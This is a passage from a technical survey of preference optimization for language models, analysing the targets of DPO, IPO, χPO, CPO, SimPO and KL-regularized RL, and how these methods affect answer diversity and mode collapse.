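which is lowest when $\sigma(h)=p$, or $h=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best predictor under this loss is always the log-odds of the raters' preference, whatever those preferences look like. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are reward differences, and the policy that fits them obeys the log-odds rule. That policy is $\pi^*$.

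For the argument to hold, the policy class must contain $\pi^*$, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, and comparisons must link every response to every other. The links can be indirect, since comparing A with B and B with C determines how A compares with C. Under these conditions, how often each pair appears in the data doesn't affect the minimum, because the minimum fits every pair exactly.

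*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that DPO's target is not the tilted distribution. That can't be right when all three conditions hold, because the tilted distribution is then the only policy that fits every pair exactly. The dispute is therefore interesting only when a condition fails.

### One-sided labels

A typical preference dataset has one comparison per prompt and one label per comparison. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that, taken at face value, such data implies that the preferred response wins with probability 1, which a Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap.

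*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL anchor fails when a pair has a single label. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum, so the fitted policy moves toward giving the rejected response zero probability at every value of $\beta$. Adding labels helps slowly, because the same problem occurs whenever the raters are unanimous. If 80% of raters would prefer a response and three of them label the pair, they all agree about half the time.

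$\beta$ still affects how far the policy has moved by the time the loss is small. Reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes $h\approx4.6$, which multiplies the odds by about 100 at $\beta=1$ and by about $10^{20}$ at $\beta=0.1$. So $\beta$ matters if training stops early, but it no longer determines the policy that training approaches.

An explicit reward model faces the same infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because practitioners regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits. This keeps the gaps finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate stage in which to underfit. The argument is a bit too pessimistic about real networks, which share parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps much as repeated labels on one pair would. But a large model that trains for long enough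 can memorize the individual labels and escape that limit.

Their remedy changes what the policy is rewarded for. They consider objectives of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the comparisons and $\Psi$ is any nondecreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective. On that scale, going from a 50% to a 73% preference is worth as much as going from 98% to 99.3%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, so a response's reward is its average win rate against $\mu$. That can't exceed 1, and the anchor keeps its force even when the raters are unanimous. The loss on a labeled pair becomes

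$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For a single label, the loss is now lowest at a specific shift in the log-odds, 0.5 nats at $\beta=1$ and 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$, and rises if the policy overshoots.

IPO therefore targets the tilted distribution for a different reward, one that also depends on the responses in the comparison pool, and is not just a more careful way to reach the same $\pi^*$. In the three-response example, with comparisons drawn from the reference model, C's average win rate is 0.39 higher than A's. At $\beta=1$, IPO's target raises the odds of C against A by a factor of 1.5, while the Bradley-Terry reward raises them by a factor of 7.4, so the same $\beta$ anchors the policy much more tightly under IPO.

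### Responses nobody compared

Both losses depend on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each labeled pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the losses keep these ratios near the reference model's without keeping the policy itself near the reference model.

Suppose the raters in the example compare only A and B. At $\beta=1$ the loss is lowest whenever B is 0.27 times as probable as A. The tilted distribution satisfies this, with probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061 for A, B and C. A policy that gives A 0.8% of the time, B 0.2% and C 99% also satisfies it and has exactly the same loss, although it is 4.5 nats from the reference model. The loss doesn't depend on C's reward, so C could be gibberish.

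*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that policies with the lowest possible IPO loss can have unbounded KL divergence from the reference model. Its example has three responses, one of which never appears in a comparison. IPO's uniqueness theorem rules this out only when the comparisons cover every response the reference model can give.

RLHF computes its penalty on responses that the policy generates, so moving 99% of the probability to C would incur a penalty of 4.5 nats times $\beta$, no matter which responses the raters had compared. The reward model's error on C could still exceed that. With DPO, only the starting point, the optimizer and the way the network generalizes work against the move, and they aren't always enough. As Wills and colleagues note, both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way, and the lost probability has to go to responses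 outside the pair.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure for training on a fixed dataset, because it grows too slowly as the policy leaves the data behind. They measure coverage with the coefficient

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the KL formula without the logarithm. A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a coverage coefficient of 100. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the figures are 13.8 nats and a million. The second number tracks ignorance better. If the reference model generates the responses for comparison, one that it gives once in a million samples will probably never reach a rater, and no amount of care in fitting the rewards makes up for that.

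Their algorithm, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with this coefficient. In the code it is a one-line change to DPO, with the implicit reward

$$\beta\,(v+\log v),\qquad v=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

in place of the logarithm alone. For probability ratios well above 1 the first term dominates, so the ratio rises roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With complete data and $\beta=1$, the target in the example is 0.845, 0.134 and 0.021. C's probability roughly doubles, where the KL penalty alone lets it rise sixfold.

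Under the guarantee, the number of preference comparisons χPO needs to do about as well as any given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. For methods without this kind of caution, the number depends on the worst coefficient of any policy the network can represent, which is extremely large for a language model. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, so with a reasonable amount of data χPO can't end up much worse than the reference model. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

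χPO's drawback is that it holds back rare responses even when they aren't bad. That seems a good trade when there are few comparisons, but if many comparisons include C, the extra caution lowers reward without any benefit.

### When no policy fits every comparison

The remaining condition concerns what the network can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the implicit reward that best predicts the raters' choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the network can represent the true reward. Otherwise, DPO produces a compromise that depends on the pair counts.

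Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, $\theta$. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 2. The preference labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

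Even when the raters' preferences stay the same, DPO's result can depend on which responses they compare. If nearly all comparisons at $\beta=1$ are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair by raising $\theta$ to about 1, which lowers the best response's probability from 33% to 9% and the expected reward to 1.85. If nearly all are between the first and second, $\theta$ ends near $-0.5$ and the expected reward is 2.20.

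RLHF with the correct reward can't fail like this. The reference model is one of the policies available to it and has a penalty of zero, so the policy it produces must have at least as high an expected reward as the reference model. DPO fails here even though the starting policy covers every response, giving each a one-in-three chance.

It is less clear how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues correctly reply that the number of possible responses is far larger still, and their general analysis covers policies close to the reference model. Their fix, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable number that absorbs the part of the reward the policy can't express. These numbers are restricted so that they don't change which policy RLHF would choose. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of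 hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These results support the method, but they don't show that the gain comes from correcting misspecification.

Even an unlimited network can't fit preferences that no reward explains. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model they must add up to 2 for A over C, or 88%. If the raters in fact choose A over C only 73% of the time, their ranking is perfectly consistent and still no reward fits it. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best DPO can do is to predict 66%, 66% and 80%. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of misfit by how far the log-odds are from adding up around triangles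 of responses, and show that a bigger network doesn't remove it. The same misfit affects the reward model in RLHF, so it is no argument for either method. (Pooling raters who disagree is one common way to produce it.)

### When the rejected response stays on top

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that DPO rewards the policy for making the preferred response more probable relative to the reference model. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the policy can lower its loss on a pair while still giving the rejected response more often than the preferred one.

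Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ for a policy's log-odds on a pair, and $\Delta r$ for the reward difference. By the log-odds rule, the rejected response is at least as probable as the preferred one under $\pi^*$ whenever

$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\le-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues say that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if this never happens in the dataset. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, they found it in 45.5% of pairs.

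The reward scale makes that figure hard to interpret. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ in their data was 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference means raters choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not in log-odds units. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ was 47 nats, presumably due in large part to differences in length. The $\Delta r/\beta$ correction is so small next to this spread that the pairs meeting the condition are mostly ones where the reference model already gave the rejected response a higher probability.

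Their proposal, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_\pi]$ to the anchored objective, which directly rewards the policy for preferring what the raters preferred. In the loss this becomes a margin that the policy has to clear:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

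A large enough $\gamma$ guarantees that the optimum favors the preferred response in every training pair. But for whole responses the margin can be extremely large. If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability one half, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{60}$. Unless the implementation rescales the margin, every pair keeps its full weight throughout training. This has the same effect as dropping the weights, which Rafailov and colleagues found can make a model degenerate.

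In the main experiment, CPO and DPO started from the same Llama model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the figures were 26.6% and 25.1%. Yang and colleagues then damaged the reference model on purpose by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the data, and trained on the rest. The last two columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

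| Share of data used to damage the reference model | Pairs that meet the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO does much better than DPO with the damaged reference model, and Yang and colleagues call it robust to a bad reference model. But the damage still lowered its score by 6 to 10 points from the 34.0% it reached with the same grader and an undamaged reference model.

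### Does the equivalence fail?

The experiments support CPO reasonably well, but the equivalence theorem does not hold. According to the paper's own appendix, DPO's central substitution is valid whichever response $\pi^*$ favors. Another appendix acknowledges that the RLHF optimum also favors the rejected response in these cases.

The remaining argument is a proof that $\pi^*$ doesn't minimize the DPO loss when the condition is met. It relies on the claim that, starting from $\pi^*$, a small increase in the preferred response's probability on one pair lowers the loss. This is true if every label on that pair favors the same response. But then the loss also falls when the condition is not met, so the proof would show that the two methods never agree. The result comes from one-sided labels, the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described. Once the loss includes the minority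 labels, raising the preferred response's probability above its value under $\pi^*$ increases the loss.

For example, with $\beta=1$, C's reference log-odds against A are −4.5, its reward is higher by 2, and raters choose it 88% of the time. The condition holds, since −4.5 is below −2. The RLHF optimum has log-odds of −2.5, so it gives A about 12 times as often as C. The DPO loss with representative labels also has its minimum at −2.5. The push toward C is proportional to $0.88-\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the distance moved from −4.5. It reaches zero at $h=2$, so the policy stops at the optimum.

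If all the labels favor C, the push is $\sigma(-h)$, which never reaches zero. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 as the policy passes $\pi^*$, and 0.011 when A and C become equally probable. So DPO now has no finite target and would eventually favor C, but the push shrinks by a factor of 45 before it does. This slowdown is the part of the paper's diagnosis that is correct, and it applies to real models too. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose reference log-odds are −47 has a push of only 0.009 when the policy makes both responses equally probable. Yang and colleagues report that under DPO many pairs got stuck just short of that point.

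A policy that still favors A may therefore have reached its target, or it may have stalled before reaching a different one. More training helps only in the second case. In the first, making C the most likely response requires changing the objective, by lowering $\beta$ below 0.444, choosing a better reference model or adding a term as CPO does. RLHF would need the same change.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is bad without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal, meaning that it gives responses in proportion to human preferences. Suppose raters prefer one response 73% of the time and the reference model already gives it 73% of the time. At $\beta=1$, DPO moves it to 88%. This departs from the ideal, but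 it is the optimum of the anchored objective, because the tilted distribution multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds even when the two already agree. The result is therefore a reason to doubt the objective, which RLHF shares.

### Training without a reference model

Some later methods drop $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the loss. The best known is SimPO, from 2024, whose implicit reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the average log-probability per token times a constant. SimPO also requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a fixed margin. Yang and colleagues describe SimPO as a heuristic that doesn't correspond to any KL-regularized objective.

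It is possible to say what it aims at, though. Leaving out the margin and assuming Bradley-Terry preferences with full coverage, the loss is lowest when

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,(r(x,y)-c)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $c$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The reference model has disappeared. Among responses of equal length this is a tilted distribution whose reference model finds them all equally likely, with $\beta$ divided by the length. If A, B and C were one token each, their probabilities at $\beta=1$ would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. C comes out on top because nothing records that it was rare.

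A model that reached that target would produce mostly nonsense, because nearly all token sequences are nonsense and raters never see them. SimPO works because training starts from a competent model and stops long before reaching the target. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO scored 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, slightly above DPO, and 30.0% on Arena-Hard. ORPO, which also has no reference model and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, scored 17.3% and 21.7% on the same benchmarks. In such methods the starting model still acts as an anchor, but its strength depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps rather than on a term in the objective.

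## Which good answers survive: diversity and rare responses

Many prompts have several good answers. A theorem may have two proofs, and a request for a short story has countless good responses. The log-odds rule determines how the anchored optimum divides probability among a prompt's good answers.

### Two correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer 30% of the time, a rare correct answer 2% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both correct answers get a reward of 1, so the reward term in the log-odds rule is zero, and the common answer stays 15 times as likely as the rare one for every β.

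| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| → 0 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0 |

The rare answer becomes up to three times as probable because it takes a share of the probability that wrong answers lose, but its probability relative to the common answer never increases. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β doesn't help. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the formula already includes every answer's reward.

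A small β makes the trained model strongly favor one response over another even when their rewards barely differ. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up 1.1 times as probable as the other at $\beta=1$, 22,000 times at $\beta=0.01$ and about $2.7\times10^{43}$ times at $\beta=0.001$. Raters barely distinguish responses 0.1 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale.

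When the better response is also the rarer one, β determines which is more likely after training, as with A and C in the earlier example. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two good regions. The log-odds rule predicted a switch at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the preferred region changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A much smaller β nearly eliminates one region, and a much larger β keeps more of the bad responses.

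### Would the other KL direction help?

A common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says that current RLVR methods are susceptible to mode collapse, meaning concentration on a single kind of solution, because they minimize the reverse KL divergence, the direction the usual penalty uses. Forward KL, the other direction, is reputed to cover every kind of solution.

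The reputation comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. If one fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL stretches the curve over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible enough model matches both peaks under either divergence. They also show that reversing the penalty in the anchored objective changes the target itself. Maximizing expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ gives

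$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their reference odds survive here too.

The new target isn't reliably broader, either. Take the earlier example in which A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta=1$, the forward penalty gives probabilities of 0.445, 0.088 and 0.467, with an expected reward of 2.02. The usual penalty reaches the same expected reward at $\beta\approx0.438$, with probabilities of 0.328, 0.322 and 0.350. The forward penalty gives B, the second-best response, much less probability than the usual penalty does, even though it is supposed to be mass-covering, because its multiplier rises steeply only for rewards close to the maximum.

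The direction of the KL matters more when the network cannot represent the target, as in the pass/fail experiment below. The argument in *Beyond Mode Collapse* has merit in those cases, but reverse KL doesn't cause collapse by itself.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

An older claim is that the KL penalty protects diversity. Korbak and colleagues argued that maximizing reward alone collapses the model's distribution, and that adding the penalty turns training into Bayesian inference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a corollary that the anchored optimum "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", because it keeps some probability on every response that the reference model can give.

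The mathematics is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as $10^{-43}$, and nobody will ever sample a response that rare. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers a more useful definition of collapse. It takes only the correct responses, computes the entropy of the distribution over distinct kinds of solution, and exponentiates it to get an effective number of kinds. Collapse occurs when training substantially reduces this number. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones doesn't count as collapse, because that is successful learning.

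In the two-answer example, the effective number is 1.26 in the reference model and at every β. By this definition, the anchored optimum causes no collapse when rewards are pass/fail. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one correct answer, but the reference model was already that concentrated. With unequal rewards and a small β, the optimum does remove diversity that the reference model had, and a perfect optimizer would remove more of it than a poor one.

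*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested how much diversity the KL penalty preserves in a model with half a billion parameters. On the planning task PantryPlan, the initial model scored 0.91 for diversity among correct solutions. After training with $\beta=0.3$, it scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. A rival method, which rehearses correct solutions found during training, scored 0.56 for diversity and solved 79.7%. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty gave a diversity score of only 0.10, and the model solved 20.7% of problems, compared with 81.6% for the rival method. A strong anchor can therefore preserve the variety in a reference model's answers when that model is broad, but on some tasks it also preserves wrong answers.

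### Rewarding rare answers more

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose rewards whose tilted distribution is diverse. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks the good response $z$ that the reference model finds most probable. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

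and the rest keep their original rewards. The bonus is exactly large enough to cancel the reference model's preference, since $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$ for every good response. In the two-answer example at $\beta=1$, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 3.71, and the target becomes 0.353, 0.353 and 0.294. In practice, MARA picks $z$ from the current batch of samples.

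In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, had to output either 1 or 2 in a fixed format, and either number earned a reward of 1. In all but one run of ordinary anchored training, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model favored. In many MARA runs, it learned to give both about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

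A second test used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on chat prompts with a learned reward and evaluated on creative questions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO are standard training algorithms. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt.

| Method | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
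| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward version did best overall. The usual version's gain in distinct answers is smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. Every trained model's answers varied less in meaning than the untrained model's. In two drug-design tasks, MARA increased the number of high-scoring molecules found by 4% to 12%, but did not consistently increase broader structural variety.

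MARA's theoretical target gives every passing response the same probability, which is a drawback for text because far more long, strange texts pass a typical checker than short, sensible ones. If a math checker checks only the final answer, a response with pages of nonsense followed by the right number gets as much probability as a clean proof. MARA probably avoids this problem in practice because it changes rewards only for responses that the policy has sampled, and a policy that starts from a competent model rarely samples nonsense.

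### When training loses more than its target does

Some results of the number experiment are also puzzling. The rewards for 1 and 2 were equal, so the anchored optimum keeps the base model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, runs that gave only one number favored that number more than the optimum does, and any run that settled on 2 had shifted the odds in the wrong direction.

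Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the dynamics of maximizing expected reward. In an idealized model where training adjusts a softmax over outcomes by gradient ascent, the odds of two outcomes change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average reward. In the two-answer example, $a=0.68$ for both correct answers at the start. The common answer's term is 0.204 and the rare one's is 0.014, so the common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal.

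Sinha and colleagues say that KL regularization doesn't affect this result as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding the penalty changes the objective, whose gradient is then zero at the tilted distribution. Because the penalty's pull back toward the reference odds is proportional to β, the policy can still drift far at $\beta=0.001$ before the penalty offsets the drift. The fix from Sinha and colleagues divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current frequency, so that without a penalty the policy settles where probability is proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

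Random sampling can also reduce diversity among correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that an ideal update with pass/fail rewards leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged, but real updates estimate those proportions from a few samples. If every response gets a reward of 1, the average update is zero, yet under their assumptions the policy's expected entropy still falls with each step. They propose penalizing only changes in the distribution among correct answers, so training can still move probability away from wrong ones.

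### Preference collapse

When answers are a matter of taste or opinion, one might want the policy to reproduce the split among raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the anchored optimum generally fails to do this, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the policy almost never gives the minority's answer.

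Suppose 60% of raters prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, and each drink corresponds to a single response. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log 1.5\approx0.41$, and the policy's odds of coffee over tea are the reference model's odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the share of coffee responses.

| Reference model's share of coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
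| 90% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |

The policy matches the raters' split between answers only when $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives those answers equal probability, unless the errors from $\beta$ and the reference model happen to cancel. At $\beta=1$, a skewed reference model makes the majority answer's share too large or too small, depending on which answer it favors. At smaller $\beta$, the majority answer gets almost all the probability.

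Without the KL penalty, the optimal share of coffee is 100%. The penalty keeps some tea in the policy, but at the usual values of β it is too weak to keep much. It is therefore odd that *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes this loss of diversity to the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty or bonus would reproduce the raters' split exactly. Let $R(\pi)$ be a term added to a response's reward that depends on the response's probability. Maximizing $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$, subject to the probabilities summing to one, requires

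$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_i R'(\pi_i)+\lambda=0$$

for every response. A policy that matches the raters has $\pi_i=e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, so $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum, because $C_2/\pi$ contributes the same total whatever the policy is. The remaining term, $-\log\pi$, averages to the policy's entropy. The matching objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with an entropy weight of 1 and no reference model.

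Without a reference model, only the reward discourages nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on this objective, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. They therefore kept the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and used the ordinary KL penalty for the others.

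The KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's, averaged over pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both are improvements, but the odds are still far from matching. In the OPT run with the lowest divergence, responses also became about twice as long, and entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71, although an entropy bonus should raise it. The measure is also flawed, because a longer text is usually far less probable, whatever opinion it expresses. If 60% of people want coffee, the policy should recommend coffee in 60% of its responses, however it words them, and comparing the probabilities of two exact texts doesn't test that.

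Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control diversity separately. The KL penalty equals a cross-entropy term, which penalizes text that is improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's entropy. They weight the cross-entropy by $\beta$ and the entropy by $\alpha$, which makes the optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\exp(r/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference probability of 90% for coffee, the policy's probability of coffee is 65%, compared with 99.8% under the standard KL penalty.

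In their experiments, however, values of $\alpha$ between β and 1 worked best. One explanation they offer is noise. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. Amplifying the majority then works like taking a vote, which is a good way to remove errors and a bad way to represent opinions. Xiao and colleagues also limit their goal to prompts without a single correct answer. (What minority raters lose when a policy overrides them is a separate question.)

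### The reference model conditioned on passing

For pass/fail rewards, the natural target is the reference model conditioned on passing, which the tilted distribution approaches as β shrinks to zero:

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{A}\ \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $A$ is the share of the reference model's responses that pass. Dymetman shows that of all policies that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, $\log(1/A)$. It is ideal in the sense of changing nothing except the failures, so it also keeps the 15-to-1 odds between the common and the rare correct answer.

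A real network may be unable to represent this distribution. Dymetman argues that a small β makes the problem worse, because training then favors even a small gain in the pass rate over closeness to the reference model. A network can learn to repeat a few passing responses much more easily than it can learn to reproduce all of them in the right proportions.

To illustrate, he uses sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which 9 of the 27 sequences do, and the reference model passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, so the first token cannot directly affect the third. At $\beta=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The conditioned reference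 model gives the other six passing sequences about 49% of the probability.

The bigram limit explains the fall from nine sequences to three. In a policy that always passes, each middle token can follow only one first token, so the policy can use at most one sequence for each of the three middle tokens. But the limit can't explain the fall from three to one. A policy that draws a random first token and copies it twice also always passes, and with the right probabilities it is closer to the reference model than a policy that always gives 000. It scores higher at every positive β, so gradient ascent must have stopped at a worse solution. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model without this limit. Starting that model from a solution for a moderate β, instead of from the reference model, greatly reduced the collapse.

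He proposes minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead, which penalizes a policy for missing any passing response. The reverse direction is infinite for any policy that can ever fail, so it is useless as an objective. In the bigram example, the best policy by this measure kept the variety but passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. So when a network is too limited to be both correct and varied, changing the divergence trades correctness for variety. A user who can check many attempts may want that trade, but one who sees a single answer probably won't.

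### Rare reasoning paths

Researchers often measure the variety of a model's answers to math problems by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR reliably raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) attributes this partly to the KL anchor. It cites a theorem that any correct response with more than a certain small probability after training already had more than that probability in the reference model.

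The theorem depends on how many responses training draws per problem. The anchored optimum multiplies the probability of a correct response by up to $1/A$, or 100 on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time. A response that starts just below the threshold can therefore end up above it. But if training draws only a few responses per problem, a line of reasoning with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in a successful response.

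SAGE reshapes the anchor to make such responses more likely to appear. It replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the penalty with $q\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the guide function $q$ is larger for responses that deserve more exploration, so the target becomes proportional to $q\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This is equivalent to adding $\beta\log q$ to the reward. Unlike MARA, which gives its bonus only to responses that have already proved good, SAGE gives one before a response has been checked for correctness. In the best version, $q$ increases at tokens where the policy is very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the reasoning could often branch there.

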